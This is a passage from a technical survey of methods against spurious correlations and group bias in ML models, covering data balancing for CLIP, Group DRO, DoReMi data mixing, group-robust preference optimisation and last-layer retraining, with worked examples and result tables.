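$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right|\le\epsilon_R \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right|\le\epsilon_D$$

for every attribute $k$ and occupation $r$, with small tolerances $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$. Take 80 male and 20 female pilots and a target of one half. The condition for pilots holds if the men have a weight of 0.25 and the women a weight of 1, because both then add up to 20. M4 reads through the examples one at a time, raises the penalty on any condition that they violate, and otherwise keeps the weights close to a chosen average.

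M4 eases the counting problem from the discussion of groups by balancing attributes against labels in pairs. The number of conditions then grows with the number of attributes times the number of labels, so ten attributes and 1,000 classes give about 10,000 conditions instead of over a million groups. However, M4 can miss a correlation that appears only when two attributes occur together. Someone also still has to name the attributes and labels before automatic annotation can detect them in the images and captions.

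In the experiments, the weights were the probabilities of keeping each example, and sampling removed about 10% of the data. The results therefore show that changing the mix of web-scale data affects the model, but the experiments didn't test large loss weights. A very rare group would need far more extreme reweighting than a 10% reduction in the data.

To see when balancing has to happen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched between original and balanced data partway through training. They measured representation bias as the model's average preference for "man" or "woman" on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. The most recent training data largely determined this preference, even when they made up only the last 10% of training. Association bias, measured as the difference in how strongly the model linked men and women with occupations, changed gradually and depended on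 how much of the training had used balanced data. Whether those data came first or last hardly mattered.

The experiments don't establish the reason for this difference, but a likely one is that a general preference for "man" works like a single offset, which every picture of a person can help to correct. Links between gender and occupations are many separate pieces of knowledge, and only the comparatively few pictures of nurses can correct the link between women and nursing. Shortcuts resemble the occupation links, which are slower to correct, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

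They also tried balancing gender against proxies, a list of further concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase" that a language model had suggested. Without proxies, a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Adding proxies reduced representation bias further, since it removed more of the contexts in which the model favours one gender, but it made association bias worse. M4 probably could not satisfy all the conditions that the longer list imposed, so the balance between gender and occupation worsened as the balance between gender and proxies such as briefcases improved.

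After balancing, the models recognised men and women about as well as before. Classification improved on average, but retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption) got worse. This happened because balancing had the side effect of removing mostly pictures of people, so the models were trained on more objects. That helped on ImageNet, which contains few people, but hurt on the retrieval benchmark COCO, where more than 40% of the pictures show people.

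This loss of quality disappeared in a larger run with SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training loss. Two models trained on ten billion examples, after a filter had removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. The balanced model was slightly better on ImageNet (77.5% against 77.0%) and at finding captions for COCO images (87.1% against 86.0%). Its association bias was lower too. When the model had to pick which of two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, showed a person with a given occupation, the largest gap between the genders was as follows on three datasets:

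| | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Balanced data | 29.9 | 33.7 | 20.5 |

Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the gap, much less than a developer might expect from the 60–70% figure reported by Girrbach and colleagues. Part of the remainder may come from annotation errors and unlisted proxies. None of these measurements is a worst-group accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many more female pilots the balanced model would recognise.

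## Group-robust training: minimising the loss of the worst group

Reweighting usually fixes the weights by group size before training starts, but a small group can be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group DRO instead changes the weights during training, raising them for groups with a high loss. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$. In practice, the average over the group's training examples takes its place. The objective can also be written with group weights $q_g$ that are never negative and add up to one:

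$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms are equal because the weighted sum is largest when the group with the highest loss has all the weight. So if the worst group has a loss of 0.3, the loss on any mixture of the groups is at most 0.3, even one that is almost entirely waterbirds on land.

### One update by hand

The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model:

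$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q L_h(\theta)}},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

$\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are the step sizes. In practice, each step estimates the losses from a few examples, and the method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its loss is $\theta^2$ on group A and $(1-\theta)^2+0.5$ on group B. Group B is harder because its loss can't fall below 0.5. Training starts at $\theta=0.5$ with equal weights, $\eta_q=1$ and $\eta_\theta=0.1$.

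1. The losses are 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B.
2. Multiplying the weights by $e^{0.25}$ and $e^{0.75}$ gives 0.642 and 1.058. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.3775 and 0.6225.
3. At $\theta=0.5$ the slopes of the two losses are 1 and −1, so the weighted gradient is $0.3775-0.6225=-0.245$. The parameter moves to 0.5245.
4. The losses are now 0.275 on A and 0.726 on B.

Repeating these steps brings $\theta$ to 0.75, where the losses are equal. Suppose that 95% of the training examples belong to group A. Three ways of training then lead to different solutions:

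| Training | $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Equal group weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Group DRO | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Equal weights make up for the small size of group B but not for its difficulty. Fixed weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would give the same solution as Group DRO here, but they can't be worked out from the group sizes. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as in this example), though finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. Neural network losses are not convex, and for non-convex losses they construct an example in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

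They also compared the two remedies on real data. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal group weights, by resampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

The difference is clearest on MultiNLI, where equal weights did slightly worse than no remedy, apparently because they overemphasised the rarest group. On Waterbirds, Group DRO used an extra correction for group size, described below. Without that correction, it scored 84.6% and 86.0% in other experiments in the paper, below the result for equal weights.

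### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

Like fixed weights, Group DRO achieves little once a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this with regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either penalised large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than is standard or stopped training early, after one pass through the image datasets and three through MultiNLI.

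| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | not reported |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | not reported |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

The paper's text says that Group DRO brings no improvement under standard settings. This is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 17 points. The larger gains on CelebA and MultiNLI did require regularisation. (A stronger penalty did not help the language model BERT on MultiNLI, so early stopping is the only successful version there.)

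Regularisation helps Group DRO and harms ERM because a restricted network can't fit every training example. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM fit the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the training images fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO's stayed at 97.5%.

Small groups still suffer more from overfitting. In the penalised Group DRO model, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimised

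$$\max_g\left(L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right),$$

which treats small groups as if their loss were higher. At $C=2$, their best setting, waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27 and landbirds on land only 0.03. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

They also tested Group DRO with badly chosen groups. On CelebA, they replaced the recorded gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore work with a rough stand-in for the spurious attribute, although web data has far more than 64 possible groups.

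### Topics as groups

Language models in pretraining avoid the problem of fitting the training data perfectly, but their losses are hard to compare between groups. A group made up of phone numbers will have a high loss however good the model is, so the original Group DRO objective would keep raising that group's weight to no effect.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem when they applied worst-group training to small language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They first showed a failure of ordinary training. A model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity rose to 43, even though the model had seen news in addition to reviews.

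Their remedy, topic CVaR, sorts the training sentences into ten topics by the words they contain. It then minimises the loss on the worst mixture of topics, in which no topic has more than $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data. With $\alpha=0.2$, a topic that makes up 4% of the training data can have a weight of at most 20%. The cap prevents a tiny, odd topic from taking over. In place of the plain loss, the method uses a baselined loss,

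$$\mathbb{E}_{x\mid z}\left[\log p(x\mid z)-\log p_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $p(x\mid z)$ is the true probability of sentence $x$ in topic $z$. This measures how far the model is from the best possible model of that topic. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it provides an estimate of the topic's difficulty.

The robust model trained on the mixture with 10% reviews had a perplexity 5.5 points lower than the ordinary model, recovering about half of the damage. Its perplexity was also about four points lower on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the method was run without topics, the worst mixture could consist entirely of garbled sentences, and perplexity exceeded 80. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, because news is harder to predict.

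### DoReMi: worst-group training as a way to mix data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use Group DRO to decide how much text from each source a large language model should see. Their groups are domains such as Wikipedia, GitHub or scientific papers. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture.
2. Train a small proxy model of the same size with Group DRO over the domains, and record the average weight of each domain over the whole run.
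3. Use these averages as the sampling shares for the large model, and train it in the ordinary way.

In step 2, the loss for each domain is the excess loss, averaged over tokens:

$$\max\{\ell_\theta-\ell_{\text{ref}},\,0\},$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the proxy's loss on a token and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. Suppose both models have a loss of 6 on random strings, while on legal text the proxy has 3.0 and the reference model 2.4. The plain loss would favour the random strings, on which neither model can improve. The excess loss is zero for the strings and 0.6 for legal text, where the reference model shows that a lower loss is possible. Xie and colleagues also tried weighting by the proxy's loss alone or by the reference model's loss alone, and neither worked as well.

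In the main experiment, the reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters and the large model had 8 billion. The training data came from the 22 domains of The Pile. With DoReMi's mixture, the large model's average accuracy on five one-shot tasks (question answering and word prediction with a single example in the prompt) was 6.5 points higher than with The Pile's default mixture. It took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the default mixture gave after 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. On another collection, with eight domains, a second round of DoReMi produced a mixture that performed as well as one developers had tuned on the test tasks.

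DoReMi raised the share of a large sample of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%, although a worst-group method might be expected to favour rare sources. Perplexity still improved in all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that the model learns much of what it needs for one domain from the others.

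Only the proxy model, not the large one, goes through Group DRO. At 280 million parameters, the proxy beat an ordinary model of the same size in 19 of 22 domains. At one billion, it was worse in all 22, and its log-perplexity in the worst domain was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. Group DRO therefore failed on its own objective at that size, although the domain weights it produced were still useful. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is multiplying losses by weights instead of resampling. They hardly tuned the method's settings, so the failure may not be general.

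### Do learned mixtures beat simple ones?

The Pile's default mixture was a matter of judgement, so beating it doesn't show that a worst-group method is needed. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared DoReMi and other methods with the simplest alternative, an equal share for every source. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity, averaged over the sources:

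| Sources | Perplexity with equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| GitHub, C4 (web pages) | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| CommonCrawl (web pages), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi did worse on exactly the three combinations that include code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues trace the unreliable results to how the methods estimate the effect of one source on another. A simple model of that effect is

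$$L_i^{t+1}=L_i^t-\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of source $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the amount by which training on source $j$ lowers the loss on source $i$. DoReMi in effect sets every $A_{ij}$ with $i\neq j$ to zero, as if text from one source never helped with another. Their own method estimates the whole table of effects during training, and it beat equal shares in all six cases, by 0.27 points on average.

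The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoReMi because it minimises the worst excess loss rather than the average perplexity. The models were also tiny, and five of the six combinations used only about 80 million tokens of training text.

Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, with models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. They compared nine mixtures, including three versions of DoReMi, on coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. UniMax did best, both when text was plentiful and when the models had to reuse some of it. It requires no extra training, and it makes the shares of the sources as equal as it can without repeating any source more than a set number of times. For example, with sources of 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens, a budget of 60 billion and no repetition, it takes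 1, 10 and 49 billion.

The ranking of the other mixtures changed between these two conditions. Nearly equal shares worked well when text was plentiful but badly when small sources had to be repeated many times. This is a problem for any method that uses small models to choose a mixture, because a short run may never use up a source that the full run repeats. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) also argues that mixture experiments fail to scale because of differences in repetition.

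*DataFlex* (2026) reports a more favourable result, comparing DoReMi with the natural proportions of the sources. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, DoReMi lowered log-perplexity from 3.409 to 3.358. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 25.17% to 25.62%, but this gain means little because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Overall, DoReMi can improve on natural or hand-picked proportions, but simple rules based on the size of the sources do at least as well in the broader comparisons.

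### Why a domain is not a shortcut group

Suppose a model has to complete birthplaces in Wikipedia biographies, and the surname suggests the right country for 90% of the people. One model ignores surnames and gives every correct birthplace a probability of 0.5. Another relies on the surname and gives the correct birthplace a probability of 0.9 when the surname fits and 0.1 when it misleads:

| | Loss when the surname fits | Loss when it misleads | Loss on the whole domain |
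|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the surname | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Relies on the surname | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

The shortcut more than halves the loss on Wikipedia but more than triples it for people with misleading surnames. If Wikipedia were the worst domain, Group DRO over domains would reward the model for learning the shortcut. Groups that target the shortcut would have to separate people with misleading surnames from the rest, and both appear throughout Wikipedia. Alloula and colleagues' models had the same problem when the groups were based on the wrong attribute.

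Changing the mixture can weaken a spurious correlation when its strength differs between domains. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of domain $i$, $s_i$ the frequency of such surnames there and $\rho_i$ how often they point to the right country. In the whole mixture they do so with frequency

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i s_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i s_i}.$$

If surnames are right 90% of the time in news and 50% in family histories, and are equally common in both, moving from a 90:10 mixture of news and family histories to 50:50 lowers $\rho$ from 0.86 to 0.70. But no mixture can lower $\rho$ below its value in the domain where the correlation is weakest, so if surnames are right 90% of the time in every domain, $\rho$ stays at 0.90. DoReMi also does not necessarily give more weight to family histories, because it sets the shares by excess loss, not by $\rho_i$.

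Narrower domains would give more control. Xie and colleagues suggest forming them automatically, and *Topic Over Source* (2025) proposes weighting pretraining text by topic instead of source. But a topic such as biography would still contain people with both kinds of surname.

Xie and colleagues write that methods like theirs can reduce disparities between majority and minority subgroups. Their experiments measure perplexity by domain and accuracy on the five tasks, neither of which tests this claim. Testing it would require two models with the same architecture and amount of training, one trained on DoReMi's mixture and the other on a simple one. Both would answer questions that change the misleading cue but not the right answer, such as questions about people with typical and atypical surnames. The claim would be supported if the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of question were smaller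 for the DoReMi model. Higher accuracy on both kinds would not be enough, because the model could still rely on the surname as much as before.

A stronger experiment would deliberately add a shortcut to the training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues' invented people would suit this well. One could link surname to birthplace strongly in one domain and weakly in another, run DoReMi, and check whether the model comes to rely less on surnames and whether $\rho$ accounts for the change.

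### Known groups in post-training

Group DRO has better prospects after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a language model on data that already have labels. A common form of such data is a prompt $x$ with two answers, of which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model $\pi$ on these pairs, starting from a fixed copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by lowering

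$$-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the other answer less likely, compared with the copy.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average of this loss with its maximum over groups:

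$$\min_\pi\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\left[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\right].$$

The groups can be people from different countries, or kinds of prompt such as mathematics and chemistry. Training again raises a group's weight exponentially with its loss. Unlike the Waterbirds classifiers, the model also receives a description of the group in the prompt $x_g$. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on opinion data from around the world and report better results for the worst group and smaller differences between groups than with ordinary training.

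The objective carries over unchanged here because the groups are known and every pair has a label. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the average and the worst case. Disagreement within a group is another problem. If 30% of a group's members disagree with the majority on every question, the lowest achievable loss for that group is 0.61, compared with 0.20 if 5% disagree. The worst-group objective would keep concentrating on the more divided group even after the model had learned all it could about it. Subtracting a baseline from each group's loss, as Oren and colleagues did for topics, might help.

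Groups of people are not shortcut groups either, but preference data can be split into shortcut groups. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 80% of pairs, and a model uses length alone, with $\beta h=2$ when the longer answer is preferred and $-2$ when it isn't. Its loss is 0.13 when the longer answer is preferred and 2.13 when the shorter one is, or 0.53 on average. A model that ignores length, and has learned nothing else, has a loss of 0.69 on both kinds of pair. Ordinary DPO therefore favours the shortcut, but worst-group DPO favours ignoring length if the pairs are grouped by whether the longer answer was preferred, which a program can determine by counting words.

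*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also applies Group DRO to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. In preference training, overfitting could again be a problem. Preference datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, and a large model trained on one for several passes may fit every pair, including those in which the shorter answer won. Early stopping or a strong penalty would then matter as much as it did on Waterbirds.

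## Retraining: the whole model, a small part, or the fine-tuning stage

Reweighting and Group DRO both change how a model is trained, so applying either to a finished model requires more training. For a foundation model, that can mean repeating the pretraining, training a small new part on top of the frozen model, or changing the fine-tuning stage. The most demanding of these options takes more than a million times as much compute as the least demanding.

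### What a full run costs

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training a language model is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

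$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 500 years for this, and 10,000 such chips would need 18 days. Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens takes $4.2\times10^{18}$ operations, or about three hours of one chip's time.

Choosing a remedy's settings takes additional training runs, and research comparisons can take dozens. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained 78 networks on Waterbirds for a single comparison in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Ten pretraining runs of the size above would take $6.3\times10^{25}$ operations. A developer could choose the settings on small models, as Xie and colleagues did for DoReMi, but the best settings for a small model may not suit a large one.

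Repeating the run also achieves nothing by itself, because the same data and objective would produce much the same shortcuts. Someone has to change the data or their weights, and for that they need the data. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its 400 million image–caption pairs, so an outsider who wants a balanced CLIP has to start by collecting another dataset. The three kinds of retraining have quite different requirements:

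| Kind of retraining | Original pretraining data | Access to the model | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Needed, or a substitute of similar size | Not needed, since training starts afresh | None |
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Examples of the task or behaviour |
| New classifier on frozen embeddings | Not needed | Embeddings | Labelled examples of the task |

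A developer who has the data can also continue pretraining on a balanced version of it instead of starting again, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that this changed CLIP's links between gender and occupation only gradually.

### Refitting the last layer

The cheapest kind of retraining starts from the idea that a network may have learned the core feature and simply given it too little weight. A classifier's final layer is a linear function of the embedding $e(x)$ that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues replace only this layer:

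1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, on the skewed data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Assemble a small labelled dataset in which all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, they took all 266 waterbirds from the validation set and drew 133 landbirds at random from each background, which gives 532 images.
4. Compute the embeddings of these images and fit a new linear classifier to them.
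5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and $m$ balanced examples, step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot e(x_i)+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The last term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. This penalty matters because a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, far more than there are images. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

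| Worst group / average accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| With a new last layer | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

The new layer lowers average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Its worst-group accuracy is close to that of Group DRO on three of the four datasets, although training the layer requires group labels only for the small balanced set.

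An experiment with plain backgrounds shows why such a small change can have a large effect. The network whose training images all had matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, but when Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on birds against uniform grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without backgrounds, but on ordinary pictures the background influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

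Refitting only the last layer fails when the frozen features don't contain the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The bottom object determined the correct label. When it was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could recover the core feature even if the top digit had matched the label in every training image. When it was a car or truck, the network could fail to learn any features of the vehicle during training, and refitting worked well only if at least a few training images had a top digit that didn't match the label.

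Texture is a more realistic example of the same limit. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Training a network from scratch on images with altered textures raises this to 81.4%, but refitting only the last layer on the same images raises it to just 34.0% and cuts accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on a mixture of normal and altered images keeps accuracy at 74.5%, but the network then classifies by shape only 30.6% of the time. The frozen layers had learned mostly about texture, so a new last layer could do little to make the network use shape.

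### How pretraining affects the frozen features

Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods learn. If two networks both get a new last layer fitted to balanced data, any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy comes from their features. On Waterbirds, Group DRO beat ordinary training by 90.6% to 68.8%, but after both networks received new last layers, ordinary training was slightly ahead, by 91.1% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no group robustness method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. Most of Group DRO's benefit on these benchmarks therefore came from the weights of the last layer, which can be refitted afterwards with a few balanced examples.

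Pretraining made a much larger difference. With a suitable last layer, a ResNet-50 whose other layers were trained only on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% on Waterbirds. Training those layers on Waterbirds too raised the figure to 92.9%. For a larger network, ConvNext Large, the same training raised it only from 94.0% to 94.3%. That network was pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, especially for models with large-scale pretraining. The warning also applies to the CLIP results below, since CLIP's pretraining data surely contain many birds.

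Satellite images are a harder test because they look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. The task is to recognise 62 types of land use or building, and the groups are regions of the world. Training on satellite images improved the features of every network in the comparison, but the best network still scored only 50.6% in its worst region. A hospital or a mapping agency with unusual images may therefore have to train more than the last layer.

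For most of the image datasets, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The relationship was much weaker before refitting. A network with higher average accuracy usually has more information about the core feature, but its original last layer doesn't necessarily use it.

### Refitting with fewer labels

Building the balanced dataset requires group labels, and several researchers have tried to do without them. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced only the classes in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. On Waterbirds this worked as well as balancing the groups (92.6% against 92.4%). But the Waterbirds validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so it breaks the correlation without group labels. On CelebA, where the held-out images are as skewed as the training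 set, balancing the classes gave 73.7%, while balancing the groups gave 87.0%.

Their other method, SELF, compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training. It fine-tunes the last layer on held-out examples for which the two networks' predictions differ, because such examples tend to come from rare groups. SELF raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 83.9% and needed as few as 20 labels from the held-out data. However, LaBonte and colleagues still used a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

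Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, ran SELF again and chose the settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 43.6%, below that of ordinary training. Their own method, MARLA, restricts how far the classifier can change:

1. For each held-out example, compute the probability $p_i$ that the trained network gives to the correct label. Weight the example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$. At $\gamma=4$, an example with $p_i=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p_i=0.9$.
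2. Find the $k$ directions in which the weighted embeddings vary most, and store them in a matrix $V_k$.
3. Keep the network's original scores $f(x)$ and add a correction that depends only on these directions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top e(x).$$

MARLA trains only $A$, which has 20 entries when there are ten directions and two classes. This restriction is meant to limit the correction to the kinds of example that the network gets wrong, and it seems to help. Retraining the entire last layer with the same procedure gave 82.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.1% for MARLA.

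| Worst group / average, no group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 / 84.1 | 57.6 / 95.0 | 63.2 / 85.4 | 66.4 / 81.0 | 41.7 / 88.6 |
| SELF | 77.4 / 89.5 | 43.6 / 56.1 | 36.9 / 73.5 | 20.9 / 45.6 | 45.0 / 47.4 |
| MARLA | 90.1 / 93.7 | 82.8 / 95.2 | 71.6 / 91.4 | 69.7 / 81.2 | 75.3 / 79.6 |

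MARLA loses nine points of average accuracy on the X-rays but nothing on the other four datasets. But its weights depend on the network's mistakes, so it will also give extra weight to mislabelled examples. The main experiments used a ResNet-50, BERT and a small network for hospital records. MARLA should also work on CLIP's embeddings, but these experiments don't test that.

### Small classifiers on top of CLIP

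CLIP has no last layer for Waterbirds, so the obvious equivalent of last-layer retraining is to train a linear classifier on its frozen embeddings. Zhang and Ré found that doing this in the ordinary way can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it fell from 36.6% to 7.9% on Waterbirds and from 74.0% to 11.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy rose. The new classifier learned the shortcut from the skewed training labels, and freezing the embeddings did not prevent this.

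Their remedy is a contrastive adapter, a small two-layer network that changes each image embedding $u$ into $f(u)=W_2^\top\sigma(W_1^\top u)$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The user then classifies $f(u)$ by the closest class description, as in zero-shot classification. Training starts from an image $u$ that CLIP misclassifies. It selects images $p$ of the same class that CLIP gets right, and the images $m$ of other classes that lie closest to $u$. For each $p$, with all outputs scaled to length one, it lowers

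$$-\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}+\sum_m e^{f(u)\cdot f(m)/\tau}}.$$

One loss moves the embedding of a waterbird on land towards those of waterbirds on water and away from those of landbirds on land. A second loss keeps embeddings near the description of the correct class. Training also repeats misclassified images until they are as common as correctly classified ones.

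Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, reach similar accuracy with an even smaller classifier. Their method has three steps:

1. Project. Put the text embeddings of the class names in the rows of a matrix $Z$, and remove these directions from every image embedding by multiplying it by $\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$. Then train a linear classifier on what is left. With much of the information about the bird gone, this classifier has to rely more on the background.
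2. Probe. Divide each class into the images that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, which makes four presumed groups for Waterbirds. Train a second linear classifier on the full embeddings to predict the presumed group. During training, add $\tau\ln\beta_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1.
3. Aggregate. Drop these additions, and sum the weights of the groups that belong to the same class.

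The addition in step 2 accounts for the size of each group. With the true Waterbirds groups and $\tau=1$, it would be −4.45 for waterbirds on land and −0.32 for landbirds on land. This already makes the rare group less likely, so the model doesn't need to learn weights that do the same. Removing the additions afterwards then leaves predictions that don't favour a group because of its size.

Zhu and colleagues present a proof that the result minimises the average error over groups. The rule that minimises this error adds the likelihoods of the image under each group of a class, but summing the scores in step 3 amounts to multiplying them. If an image has likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.01 under the two waterbird groups and 0.3 under both landbird groups, adding favours waterbird (0.91 to 0.6), while multiplying favours landbird (0.09 to 0.009). Step 3 is therefore an approximation, and the experiments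 support it better than the proof does.

| Worst group / average accuracy | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (Zhang and Ré) | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Linear classifier, ordinary training | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
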